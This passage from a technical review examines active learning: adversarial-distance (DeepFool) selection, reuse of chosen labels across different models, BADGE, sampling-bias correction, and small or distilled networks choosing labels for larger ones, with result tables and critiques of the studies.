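5. Add each of these images to the training set together with its perturbed copy, both under the label that the person gave.

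The network puts an image and its adversarial copy in different classes, but both get the same label, so each label reveals at least one error to correct. Ducoffe and Precioso state that the copies can't introduce wrong labels. This is true only if the perturbation doesn't change the image's true class. Choosing the shortest perturbations makes such a change less likely.

They tested the method on two convolutional networks, LeNet5 and the deeper VGG8, and three easy datasets: MNIST digits, photographs of shoes and bags (Shoe-Bag), and doodles of cats, faces, angels and dolphins (Quick-Draw). The table gives test accuracy with 1,000 labels, averaged over five trials. Core-set selection is a diversity method that picks images to cover the whole pool, and the uncertainty method uses entropy.

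| Dataset and network | DeepFool | Core-set | Uncertainty | Random | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 98.02% | 98.03% | 96.41% | 95.31% | 99.04% |
| MNIST, VGG8 | 98.59% | 97.88% | 94.60% | 94.46% | 98.98% |
| Shoe-Bag, LeNet5 | 99.10% | 99.25% | 98.98% | 98.07% | 99.70% |
| Shoe-Bag, VGG8 | 99.50% | 99.12% | 83.75% | 97.08% | 99.50% |
| Quick-Draw, LeNet5 | 91.09% | 90.53% | 89.09% | 89.42% | 95.46% |
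| Quick-Draw, VGG8 | 93.91% | 92.62% | 91.03% | 89.94% | 96.75% |

DeepFool selection beat random selection in all six cases, by 1.0 to 4.1 points. To match the accuracy of training on all of MNIST, with a stated tolerance of half a point, LeNet5 needed 1,210 labels with DeepFool selection and 1,810 with core-set selection. On Shoe-Bag, core-set selection needed fewer labels than DeepFool selection (860 against 1,070 with LeNet5). On MNIST, the 1,210 labels produced 2,410 training images, because nearly every labelled image came with a copy, while core-set selection used only its 1,810 originals.

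Some of the baselines look unreliable. Random selection with LeNet5 on Shoe-Bag has an accuracy of exactly 98.07% at 500, 800 and 1,000 labels, and uncertainty selection with VGG8 has exactly 83.75% at every budget reported from 100 to 1,000. Averages over newly trained networks are very unlikely to repeat like this. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Discriminative Active Learning*, reviewed the published code and believe the entropy method contained a programming error. In their own experiments, averaged over 20 runs, uncertainty selection consistently beat random selection.

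### Labels chosen by one network for another

Ducoffe and Precioso then trained each network on the 1,000 labels that the other had chosen. The table adds the retained gain, which is the successor's gain from the other network's choices divided by its gain from its own. The last column gives the same ratio for core-set selection.

| Dataset | Chosen by → trained | Random | Other network's choices | Own choices | Retained gain, DeepFool | Retained gain, core-set |
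|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet5 → VGG8 | 94.46% | 97.80% | 98.59% | 81% | 71% |
| MNIST | VGG8 → LeNet5 | 95.31% | 97.93% | 98.02% | 97% | 77% |
| Shoe-Bag | LeNet5 → VGG8 | 97.08% | 99.40% | 99.50% | 96% | 100% |
| Shoe-Bag | VGG8 → LeNet5 | 98.07% | 98.75% | 99.10% | 66% | 36% |
| Quick-Draw | LeNet5 → VGG8 | 89.94% | 92.87% | 93.91% | 74% | 42% |
| Quick-Draw | VGG8 → LeNet5 | 89.42% | 89.23% | 91.09% | −11% | −1% |

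On MNIST, VGG8 as the successor kept (97.80 − 94.46) / (98.59 − 94.46) = 3.34 / 4.13, or 81%, of its gain. The successor kept at least two thirds of its gain in five of the six cases. In the sixth, LeNet5 lost all of a possible 1.7-point gain and finished 0.2 points below random selection, a difference small enough to be noise. Using the smaller network to select examples for the larger one worked well on all three datasets, and would save computation.

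Ducoffe and Precioso attribute these results to the transfer of adversarial examples. They argue that the gap between two networks' boundaries is smaller than most adversarial perturbations, so an image near one boundary should also be near the other. The weakness in this argument is that their method picks the images with the smallest perturbations, which may be smaller than the gap. Tramèr and colleagues found that boundaries were about 0.3 apart where a typical image was 1.6 from the source network's boundary. An image 0.1 from the acquisition model's boundary could then be 0.4 from the successor's. That is still closer than average, so the label may be useful, but the method might not have picked that image if it had used the successor's boundary.

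Perturbations can also transfer perfectly between two networks when distance would select different images to label for each. This is true of the two classifiers that share a score for how cat-like an image is, but answer "cat" above 0.4 and above 0.6. The selected images would score near 0.4 for the first classifier and near 0.6 for the second. To share useful labels, networks need to rank images by distance in a similar order, and a transfer rate doesn't measure that.

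The core-set results also count against the explanation. Core-set selection doesn't use adversarial examples, yet its choices beat random selection in the same five cases and failed in the same sixth case. Whatever makes labels useful to both networks must therefore be partly independent of perturbations. However, DeepFool's choices retained more in four of the five successful cases, so closeness to the boundary may also help.

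To explain the Quick-Draw failure, Ducoffe and Precioso suggest that LeNet5 has a smoother boundary, which would make VGG8's choices useful to LeNet5 but not the reverse. Their figures show the opposite. They also didn't report how often perturbations made on one network fooled the other. A proper test of their explanation would measure the transfer rate and the retained gain for many pairs of networks and check whether the two rise together.

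### What the perturbed copies contribute

The random baseline had no perturbed copies, so the gains in these comparisons could reflect better choices of images to label, extra training images that needed no labelling, or both. *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (Spiegelman, Amir and Katz, 2025) separated the two effects on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. The table shows average accuracy over 20 rounds of labelling, in points above or below random selection without copies. The ten-copy versions use a single-step gradient attack to make the additional copies.

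| Selection and copies | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, no copies | +2.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| DeepFool, one copy per label | +4.8 | +3.3 | +0.6 |
| Random, up to ten copies per label | +4.4 | +3.7 | −0.1 |
| DeepFool, up to ten copies per label | +6.4 | +4.8 | −0.4 |

The copies account for about two fifths of the original method's advantage on MNIST and all of it on the other two datasets. When both methods had up to ten copies, DeepFool selection was 2.0 points ahead of random selection on MNIST and 1.1 ahead on Fashion-MNIST, but 0.3 behind on CIFAR-10.

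These networks were much simpler than LeNet5, with one hidden layer of 32 units (128 for CIFAR-10), and averaged only about 37% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The relative sizes of the two benefits probably differ for convolutional networks. Still, a baseline without copies can't show how much the choice of images matters.

The transfer results have the same problem if the successor also received the copies, which seems likely. Copies made on LeNet5 could help VGG8 simply as extra training images, even if the images chosen using LeNet5 were no better than random ones. Testing this would require training the successor once on the chosen images without copies, and once on random images with copies made on the acquisition model.

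Spiegelman and colleagues also made copies with a formal verifier, a program that systematically searches a set range for inputs that change the prediction, or proves that there are none. These copies were more varied than those from the gradient attack. For the three existing selection methods, they improved results by an average of between 0.03 and 1 point over gradient-attack copies, a benefit the researchers describe as substantial. Each search could take up to 30 minutes. On CIFAR-10, the best combination was random selection with verifier-made copies.

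### Comparisons with simple uncertainty

DeepFool has to calculate gradients repeatedly for every image in the pool, while an uncertainty score takes one run of the network, so DeepFool is worthwhile only if it chooses better images. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz found that the two methods rank unlabelled MNIST images very similarly. DeepFool selection had a small advantage early on with small batches. With batches of 1,000 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, all the main methods they compared performed about equally well and beat random selection.

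The first-order margin may explain why the rankings are similar. If the size of the gradient varies little from image to image, ranking by distance is nearly the same as ranking by the predicted class's lead, which is a measure of uncertainty.

Larger comparisons have been less favourable to adversarial distance. In *An Empirical Study on the Efficacy of Deep Active Learning for Image Classification*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a version that replaces DeepFool with the basic iterative method (BIM), an attack that takes repeated small steps along the signs of the gradient. The table gives the average difference in accuracy from random selection, in percentage points, over five runs.

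| Dataset | Adversarial distance (BIM) | Least confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +1.44 | +1.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.25 | +1.95 |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | −0.24 | +0.34 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | +0.58 | +2.21 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes | −6.40 | +0.17 |

Least confidence did better than adversarial distance on four of the five datasets. The two matched only on MNIST, the one dataset here that Ducoffe and Precioso had also used. The attack may be part of the reason, because BIM doesn't aim for the nearest point on the boundary and so can overestimate the distance. Training the network on the unlabelled images as well gave larger gains. When the images to label were chosen at random, this did 1.1 to 8.0 points better than ordinary training.

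Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2022) also used the BIM version in *A Comparative Survey of Deep Active Learning*. They included perturbed copies in training and describe the improvement as marginal. They couldn't finish the runs on two of their larger datasets because the method has to attack every unlabelled image in every round.

The results are better for DeepFool itself. In *DRE*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2022) used it only to select images, on six combinations of dataset and network, including three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, it beat random selection by 0.6 to 3.1 points. This suggests that closeness to the boundary can help without the copies, contrary to the results from the very small networks on CIFAR-10. However, selecting images by the difference between the two highest predicted probabilities did slightly better in five of the six cases, with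 far less computation.

### Labels for networks that must resist attacks

Ducoffe and Precioso expected that training on fragile images and their copies would also make a network more robust, but they measured only accuracy on unaltered images. Guo and colleagues tested robustness and found that, with ordinary training, none of the 11 selection rules they compared produced a network that classified more than 0.2% of attacked images correctly. They then combined active learning with adversarial training, replacing the labelled images with perturbed versions made by a strong multi-step attack.

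The table compares DeepFool selection with random selection at the end of labelling. Robustness is accuracy on images altered by a standard combination of strong attacks.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, DeepFool | Accuracy, random | Robustness, DeepFool | Robustness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet5 | 72.4% | 72.6% | 18.1% | 31.9% |
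| House numbers, VGG8 | 81.8% | 81.3% | 23.2% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 78.1% | 70.0% | 35.5% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.1% | 75.3% | 36.9% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 74.5% | 73.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |

In all six cases, random selection produced a more robust network than DeepFool or any of the nine other rules. On two of the CIFAR-10 networks, using DeepFool instead of random selection raised accuracy by 6 to 8 points and lowered robustness by less than half a point, a tradeoff many teams would accept. But on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it lowered robustness by 11 and 14 points and barely changed accuracy.

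Guo and colleagues think that the rules do badly because they select unrepresentative images. On the house-number data, the more the entropies of the selected images differed from those of the whole pool, the less robust the network tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.65. This comparison covers only 11 rules, which also differ in other ways. Guo and colleagues got stronger evidence by designing a rule that selects images at random but matches the pool's distribution of entropy. Networks trained with this rule were 1.1 to 3.8 points more robust than those trained with random selection in five of six cases, and 0.4 points less robust in the other.

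Another reason may be that adversarial training is meant to keep the network's prediction constant within a set distance of every training image. This is hardest for images very close to the boundary, so labeling mainly those images may leave too few easier ones that the network could learn to classify robustly.

Robustness can also suffer without adversarial training. Hu, Guo and colleagues, in *Towards Exploring the Limitations of Active Learning*, found that image classifiers trained on selected subsets could be easier to attack than those trained on all the data, but found no such difference for text classifiers. Attacks can also change between rounds of labelling. *Robust Active Learning (RoAL)* (2024) proposes a method for this problem that improved robust accuracy on six datasets.

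## Training one model on labels chosen by another

Ducoffe and Precioso exchanged labels between only two networks, on three easy sets of images. Other researchers have run the same kind of test with many more pairs of models, mostly on text. In some pairs, the successor model does better with the other model's choices than with its own, but in others it does much worse than with random examples.

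### How a replay works

Researchers usually simulate active learning by hiding the labels of a fully labeled dataset and revealing only those for the examples a model selects. In a replay, they then train every successor model from scratch on the examples an acquisition model selected. They compare the result with the same successor trained on two other sets of equal size, one it selected itself and one chosen at random.

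With three models, each dataset allows nine pairings. In three of them, a model trains on examples it selected itself, and in the other six, it trains on examples another model selected. The examples are already labeled, so experimenters can repeat the process from many random starts. But they have to assume that the labels are equally reliable whichever examples a model selects, and people may make more mistakes on the ambiguous ones.

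### Text classifiers without pretrained networks

Lowell and colleagues simulated the labelling of four text datasets ten times each with three classifiers: a support vector machine (SVM) that works from word counts, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM. The tasks were to separate subjective from objective sentences, sort questions into six types (the TREC dataset), and tell positive from negative opinions in film reviews and in customer reviews. The table shows some contrasting accuracies, measured with 20% of the pool labelled and examples selected by entropy. Bold figures are for models trained on examples they selected themselves.

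| Dataset | Successor | Random | Chosen by SVM | Chosen by CNN | Chosen by LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | LSTM | 86.7% | 86.3% | 85.8% | **87.6%** |
| Subjectivity | CNN | 87.9% | 87.6% | **88.4%** | 88.6% |
| TREC | CNN | 76.1% | 77.7% | **77.3%** | 78.0% |
| Film reviews | LSTM | 67.2% | 65.1% | 65.8% | **67.0%** |
| Customer reviews | CNN | 74.1% | 74.5% | **74.8%** | 71.5% |

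On Subjectivity, the LSTM gained 0.9 points from labels it had chosen and lost 0.9 with labels the CNN had chosen, a retained gain of −100%. The CNN gained 0.7 points from the LSTM's labels and 0.5 from its own, a retained gain of 140%. Chosen labels, like adversarial examples, can therefore transfer well in one direction and badly in the other.

Lowell and colleagues published 128 transfer results for text classification, covering three selection rules and two label budgets. A model trained on examples chosen by another model beat one trained on randomly chosen examples in 48 of them (37.5%), matched it in 5 and did worse in 75. In 28 of those 75 cases, the gap was half a point or less. Models didn't reliably benefit from their own choices either, beating random selection in 60.9% of cases.

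The largest loss was on customer reviews, where the CNN reached 65.2% accuracy when trained on examples chosen by a committee of ten LSTMs, compared with 74.1% when trained on random ones. A mismatch between models doesn't seem to be the cause, because the same examples also lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for the SVM and by 2.6 points for a single LSTM, the same kind of model that chose them.

**Tagging names.** The results were much better when models had to mark the names of people, places and organisations in sentences. Lowell and colleagues compared a conditional random field (CRF), an older statistical method that labels a whole sentence at once, with a network that combines an LSTM and a CNN. They scored both by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the names and most of what it marks is correct. On OntoNotes, a large collection of news and other text, the CRF scored 77.6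 when trained on random sentences, 79.1 on sentences it chose itself and 78.7 on sentences the network chose, so the network's choices retained 73% of the gain. Across the experiment's two datasets, 15 of the 16 transfers beat random selection and the other matched it.

One possible reason is that most words aren't names, so a tagger may learn very little from a random sentence. If one model picks sentences with unfamiliar names, those sentences would then help train other models too.

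### Similar rankings, different benefits

Tagging had also transferred well in an earlier, broader test. In *Inspecting Sample Reusability for Active Learning*, Tomanek and Morik (2011) simulated active learning on two name-tagging datasets with five kinds of model. They did the same on five small general datasets with four kinds, including decision trees and naive Bayes (a simple classifier that treats every property of an example as separate evidence). Their score is the retained gain, calculated from the area under the learning curve, minus 1. A score of 0 means the successor kept its whole gain, and a score below −1 means it did worse than with random examples.

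On the general datasets, 15 of the 60 transfers did worse than random selection, 8 of them on a single dataset. In tagging, transfer failed only with naive Bayes as the successor, and only on one of the two datasets. Across both kinds of task, the successor did at least as well with another model's choices as with its own in about one transfer in seven, so a model's own uncertainty is not always the best guide to what it should learn from.

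No pair of models worked well on every dataset. Logistic regression trained on examples chosen by naive Bayes kept 89 to 93% of its gain on three datasets but only 10% on a fourth, and on the fifth it did worse than with random examples.

Tomanek and Morik also tested whether models that rank examples alike can share labels. They trained each model on a random sample, ranked held-out examples by the model's selection score, and compared the rankings. Agreement between two models' rankings was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with retained gain. One reason is that retained gain depends on which model chooses the examples and which trains on them, while agreement is the same either way. Another is that different sets of examples can teach a model equally well.

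This is direct evidence against assuming that two models can share labels because the same examples are hard for both. It is not conclusive, because the models were simple and some of the retained gains were as low as −335%. Ratios that unstable could hide a real correlation.

### Pretrained transformers

Engineers now usually start from a language model already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, and train it further on the labelled examples. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues ran the replay with three such models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023). They used four datasets, including Subjectivity and TREC, and three selection rules: entropy, core-set selection and BADGE. They added 50 labels at a time, up to 1,500, and repeated each replay from 20 random starts.

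BADGE combines uncertainty with diversity. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, designed it to avoid filling a batch with near-copies of one confusing example. For every unlabelled example, it assumes that the network's prediction is correct and calculates how training on that label would change the weights of the last layer. The result is a list of numbers with one block for each class i:

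gᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) · z

Here pᵢ is the network's probability for class i, yᵢ is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others, and z is the output of the last hidden layer. The length of the whole list is

‖g‖ = ‖p − y‖ · ‖z‖

The first factor is the early-error score, calculated with the predicted class in place of the correct one. It is 0.14 for an image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.64 for one with 0.55 and 0.45, so uncertain images have lists with larger magnitudes. Using the true label would never make the magnitude smaller, so BADGE never overestimates the size of the change.

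BADGE then draws examples one at a time, with probability proportional to the squared distance between an example's list and the nearest list already drawn. If three candidates are at distances of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, their chances of being drawn next are 79%, 20% and 1%. The third is nearly a copy of an earlier pick, so people probably won't have to label it.

Jelenić and colleagues compared the area under each successor's learning curve with the area for random selection. They counted a transfer as better or worse only if the difference was statistically significant.

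| Choices | Whole curve: better / no clear difference / worse | Without the first 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's, entropy | 10 / 3 / 11 | 19 / 2 / 3 |
| Another model's, core-set | 10 / 10 / 4 | 16 / 6 / 2 |
| Another model's, BADGE | 20 / 2 / 2 | 21 / 3 / 0 |
| Another model's, all 72 transfers | 40 / 15 / 17 | 56 / 11 / 5 |
| The model's own, all 36 cases | 25 / 9 / 2 | 33 / 2 / 1 |

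Models trained on labels chosen by another model did worse than those trained on their own choices, but after the first 500 labels the transfer rarely did harm. BADGE was clearly the safest rule early on. By 1,500 labels it was no safer than entropy, and each rule gave 18 clear gains, 5 unclear results and 1 loss.

### Acquisition sequence mismatch

To explain which transfers succeed, Jelenić and colleagues measured how far two models' choices differ over the course of labelling. They call this acquisition sequence mismatch. They take the batches that the two models chose at the same step, match each example in one batch with an example in the other so that the total distance is as small as possible, and average over the pairs and then over the steps:

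mismatch = (1/T) · Σₜ [ smallest possible Σᵢ d(aᵢ, bᵢ) / n ]

T is the number of steps, n is the batch size, and d is the distance between two texts, calculated from the average of each text's word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). Suppose one model picks texts a₁ and a₂ and the other picks b₁ and b₂. If a₁ is 0.3 from b₁ and 0.1 from b₂, while a₂ is 0.2 from b₁ and 0.4 from b₂, the best matching pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁. The mismatch for that step is (0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.15. Two models can therefore have a low mismatch even if they choose entirely different texts, as long as the texts are about similar things.

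Higher mismatch went with smaller gains on all four datasets, but the correlations were weak, from −0.11 on Subjectivity to −0.38 on TREC. Mismatch accounts for at most about 14% of the variation in how the transfers rank. Each dataset had 18 transfers with 20 runs each, enough for even a very weak correlation to be statistically significant.

The selection rule affected mismatch more than the choice of models did. BADGE had the lowest mismatch and core-set selection the highest. This makes the correlation harder to interpret, because BADGE might transfer well for some other reason and happen to have low mismatch. A correlation within each selection rule would be better evidence. A team also can't use mismatch to predict whether a planned transfer will work, because calculating it requires buying labels for the successor's own choices, which the team wanted to avoid.

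Later in the replay, entropy produced the most similar datasets overall, although the models had chosen the examples in a different order. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that entropy picks many similar texts from one stretch of the decision boundary, and that different models start on different stretches. BADGE spreads each batch along the whole boundary, which has a similar general shape across the models. This explanation fits the way entropy catches up after 500 labels, but they didn't test it.

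### Why the two studies disagree

Lowell and colleagues' results suggest that transferring labels is usually a mistake, while Jelenić's suggest that it is fairly safe. The datasets aren't the main reason for the disagreement, because two of them appear in both studies. On one of these, Subjectivity, 19 of Lowell's 32 transfers beat random selection, compared with all 18 of Jelenić's.

**Different definitions of success** explain part of the gap. Lowell and colleagues counted only transfers that beat the random baseline, while Jelenić and colleagues also counted those with no clear difference from it. Over the whole curve, 55 of Jelenić's 72 transfers succeeded by the looser definition, but only 40 showed clear gains.

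**The selection rule** matters too. Half of Jelenić's clear gains over the whole curve came with BADGE, a rule that didn't exist when Lowell and colleagues ran their replays. With entropy alone, 20 of Lowell's 48 transfers beat random selection and 10 of Jelenić's 24 were clearly better than random, which is 42% in each study. The match is partly a coincidence, because Jelenić's test was stricter.

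**The label budget** helps explain the results on TREC. With about 480 labels, none of Lowell's 16 TREC transfers beat random selection, but 8 of 16 did with about 950. In Jelenić's replays, 8 of 18 TREC transfers were worse than random selection over the whole learning curve, but none were when the first 500 labels were excluded. On customer reviews, however, the number of Lowell's transfers that beat random selection fell from 7 of 16 with about 300 labels to 3 of 16 with about 600.

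**Pretraining** probably matters too, but neither study isolates its effect. Lowell's neural networks started with pretrained word vectors and learned everything else from the labels, and even switching to different pretrained vectors changed the results noticeably. Jelenić's models had already learned a lot about language, so a poor set of labels could do less damage. But those models were also very similar to one another, while Lowell's SVM and LSTM had almost nothing in common. All three of Jelenić's models were 12-layer transformers, and BERT and ELECTRA had learned from the same text. Measuring the effect of pretraining would require running the same replay with pretrained and untrained copies of the same models.

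### Image models and training methods

Experiments on images suggest that how a model learns can matter more than its architecture. In *General Reusability*, Hahn, Huseljic and colleagues used ResNets of three sizes to choose 3,000 CIFAR-10 images. Some learned only from the labelled images, and others also learned from the unlabelled ones. The researchers then trained two new, wider networks on the chosen images. The table shows the accuracy of the smaller one.

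| Images chosen by | Successor learns from labelled images only | Successor also learns from unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 76.0% | 88.1% |
| ResNet-18, labelled images only (BADGE) | 79.1% | 88.5% |
| ResNet-18, also unlabelled images (BADGE) | 69.8% | 88.9% |

The ResNet-18 in the last row was one of the most accurate acquisition models, at 92.8%, compared with 78.4% for the one above it. But an ordinary successor trained on the images it chose scored 6.2 points lower than one trained on random images. This is probably because the ResNet-18 had already learned what typical images look like from unlabeled data and chose unusual ones for labeling. A successor with no other training data would then have too few typical images to learn from. The experiment used one dataset and three random starts, but a loss this large is unlikely to be noise.

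*Back to the Future* (Frickenstein, Thoma and colleagues, 2024), by engineers at BMW and university colleagues, tested how well an older model chooses data for a newer one. A car maker faces this problem because it can collect images only with the software already in its cars, but will train a later network on them. The paper found that 25 of 28 transfers between vision models beat random selection. All 20 transfers on Cityscapes succeeded. Cityscapes is a dataset of street scenes in which the network must assign a class to every pixel. The three failures were on ADE20K, a more varied dataset with 150 classes. The models used the same selection rule, entropy, and on both datasets they shared the same final layers and started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which may be why labels transferred so consistently on street scenes.

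### Sampling bias and when to correct it

All these chosen datasets have a sampling bias: some kinds of example are more common in them than in the pool. Suppose a tenth of the pool is hard, and a model gets 40% of the hard examples wrong and 5% of the rest. Its true error rate is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 8.5%. If half the chosen examples are hard, its error rate on the chosen examples is 22.5%. Training on them gives the hard examples five times the weight they have in the pool.

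The standard correction gives each example a weight equal to its share of the pool divided by its share of the chosen set. Hard examples get 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and the others get 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which brings the estimate back to 8.5%. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived a version for the usual case, in which a model never picks the same example twice. The m-th example chosen gets the weight

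v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · ( 1 / ((N − m + 1) · q) − 1 )

N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of labels, and q is the probability of picking that example at that step. The weight is 1 if every remaining example was equally likely to be picked, and lower if that example was more likely than average to be picked. The correction works fully only if every unlabelled example has some chance of being picked. A rule that always takes the highest scores doesn't meet this condition, but engineers can meet it by picking at random in proportion to the scores.

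For linear regression, training with these weights gave a model nearly as good as one trained on the whole pool. For neural networks that classified digits and pictures of clothes, the weights removed the bias but slightly lowered accuracy in most tests. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to a second bias. A flexible network fits its training examples too closely, so its loss on them is too low. Chosen examples are harder than average, which pushes the loss up. The two biases partly cancel, so correcting only one can make the network less accurate.

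They recommend the correction when a model is unlikely to overfit, when some classes are rare, or when the chosen examples are used to test a model rather than train it. They trained only the model that chose the examples. A simple successor that overfits less might benefit more from the weights than a neural network does.

In *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, van Tulder and Loog (2022) argue that no actively chosen dataset can suit every successor, because weighting can't supply examples that people never labelled. A selection rule reduces the number of labels needed by choosing fewer examples from some regions of the data. A successor whose decision boundary runs through one of those regions would learn more from random examples. If only one example represents a region, giving it a weight of 20 makes the region count properly on average, but doesn't show where within the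 region the class changes. It also gives one possibly unusual example a lot of influence.

This rules out a dataset that works for all models, but not one that works for two particular models. In their own experiments, van Tulder and Loog found that labels were reusable for some pairs of classifiers on some datasets.

### Few tests with current models

Few researchers have run a full replay between different families of current pretrained models. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA date from 2018 to 2020 and have about 110 to 125 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. More recent studies tend to use only one family. Bergna and colleagues compared narrow and wide versions of the same network. *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026) tested whether selection rules for models of chemical reactions carry over to new datasets, but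 kept the same family of pretrained models.

The closest evidence for large language models comes from testing, where Farquhar's weights are most useful. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to choose which test questions to label when estimating the loss of the 70-billion version. With 400 labels, this halved the estimation error compared with choosing questions at random (0.15 against 0.31) when the large model's prompt contained no worked examples. When the prompt included examples, the small model's choices were no better than random ones (3.00 against 2.90), even though both models belong to the same family.

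## Small networks choosing labels for large ones

In active learning, engineers retrain the acquisition model after every batch of labels, which takes a lot of computing if the model is large. A smaller network can choose which examples to label with much less computing. If the two networks belong to the same family, they have far more in common than the support vector machine and LSTM in Lowell's replays.

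### Saving computation and saving labels

Using a small network to choose which examples to label saves computing, but it reduces the number of labels needed only if its choices are better than random ones. Suppose a label costs 50 cents and a large model needs 10,000 randomly chosen examples labeled to reach the required accuracy. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

| Who chooses | Labels needed | Cost of labels | Cost of choosing | Total |
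|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | 10,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Large model | 6,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Small model | 6,500 | $3,250 | $100 | $3,350 |
| Small model, on a task where choosing doesn't help | 10,000 | $5,000 | $100 | $5,100 |

In the third row, using the small model saves $1,900 of computing, but its choices are slightly worse, so the project needs 500 more labels than with the large model. In the last row, choosing with the small model is still 20 times cheaper than with the large one, but the project would have spent less by labelling at random. Published speed-ups usually compare only the cost of choosing, so by that measure the small model looks equally good in both rows.

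### Smaller versions of the same network

Coleman and colleagues tested this on three image datasets and two sets of product reviews. They selected the examples with the least confident predictions until half the pool was labelled. The table shows the large network's error at that point, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Small → large network | Random | Large network's choices | Small network's choices | Retained gain | Selection speed-up |
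|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 → ResNet-164 | 7.5% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 95% | 7.2× |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 → ResNet-164 | 29.3% | 26.9% | 26.6% | 113% | 7.2× |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 → ResNet-50 | 27.8% | 26.3% | 26.4% | 93% | 1.6× |
| Reviews, positive or negative | fastText → VDCNN29 | 4.7% | 4.2% | 4.3% | 80% | 51.3× |
| Reviews, one to five stars | fastText → VDCNN29 | 37.9% | 37.6% | 37.7% | 67% | 43.1× |

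(VDCNN29 is a 29-layer convolutional network for text, and fastText is a very simple text classifier.)

On CIFAR-10, using a small network to choose the images saved labels as well as computing. The large network's error was 7.4% when trained on 15,000 images chosen by ResNet-20, about the same as with 25,000 random images. On the star ratings, even the large network's own choices lowered its error by only 0.3 points, so making the choices 43 times faster had little benefit. Coleman and colleagues call that speed-up uninteresting.

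The small networks were less reliable at choosing examples when few could be labelled. With a tenth of the positive and negative reviews labelled, VDCNN29's error was 5.8% when it selected the reviews itself, 6.5% when they were selected at random and 6.9% when fastText selected them, although the fastText result varied a lot between runs.

To explain why the method works, Coleman and colleagues compared how the networks ranked images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ResNets of different depths agreed about as well as repeat runs of one ResNet, which is the most agreement one could expect. On ImageNet, the entropy rankings of a MobileNet with a seventh of ResNet-50's parameters matched ResNet-50's about as well as ResNet-18's did.

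Diversity selection with greedy k-centers transferred less well. At the same budget, ResNet-164 kept 74% of its gain on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100 when ResNet-20 chose the images. This may be because the method measures distances between hidden-layer outputs, and two networks can give similar answers with very different internal representations.

Coleman and colleagues also used small networks to pick subsets of fully labeled datasets, which can shorten training but can't reduce the number of labels needed. On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-20 on all the images, kept the half that it most often misclassified after having classified them correctly, and trained ResNet-164 on that half. The whole process took 2 hours and 20 minutes, 1.6 times faster than training ResNet-164 on the full set, with no significant increase in error.

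Selecting the examples with the highest entropy instead sometimes worked better with a small network than with a large one. With 40% of ImageNet, ResNet-50's error was 34.9% when it was trained on its own selection, but 32.2% when it was trained on either ResNet-18's selection or a random one. On the star ratings, random selection gave the best results, followed by fastText's selection, and the large network's own selection was again the worst. A large network trained on every label is probably most uncertain about ambiguous and mislabelled examples, so selecting them fills the subset with poor training data.

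### Distilled acquisition models

Engineers can also make the small model by distillation, which trains it on the large model's outputs. Tsvigun, Shelmanov and colleagues tested this in *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) on two text classification and two name-tagging datasets. Their small model was DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT with 67 million parameters instead of 110 million.

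BERT did about as well when trained on examples chosen by DistilBERT as on examples it chose itself. ELECTRA, which is the same size as BERT, did clearly worse with DistilBERT's choices than with its own. It also did worse with BERT's choices, so the loss came from changing model families, not from using a smaller model. A simple convolutional network trained to classify news did worse with DistilBERT's choices than with random examples.

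The models' uncertainty followed a similar pattern. After training on 1% of the news articles, each model's confidence correlated most strongly with that of its distilled version or the model it was distilled from, except that DistilRoBERTa's correlated slightly more with DistilBERT's than with RoBERTa's.

To make labels usable across families, Tsvigun and colleagues added a step after labelling:

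1. DistilBERT chooses examples, and people label them.
2. Engineers train BERT on those labels and use it to label the rest of the pool.
3. They discard the machine labels that are most likely to be wrong.
4. They train the final model, such as ELECTRA, on the human and machine labels together.

This largely removed the loss from changing families. But the machine labels also help largely regardless of which examples people labelled. A small convolutional network did far better with this method than when it chose its own examples, because BERT learns more from a few labels and passed on some of what it had learned. Only a comparison with a model that gets machine labels from a BERT trained on random examples can show whether any of the improvement came from DistilBERT's choices.

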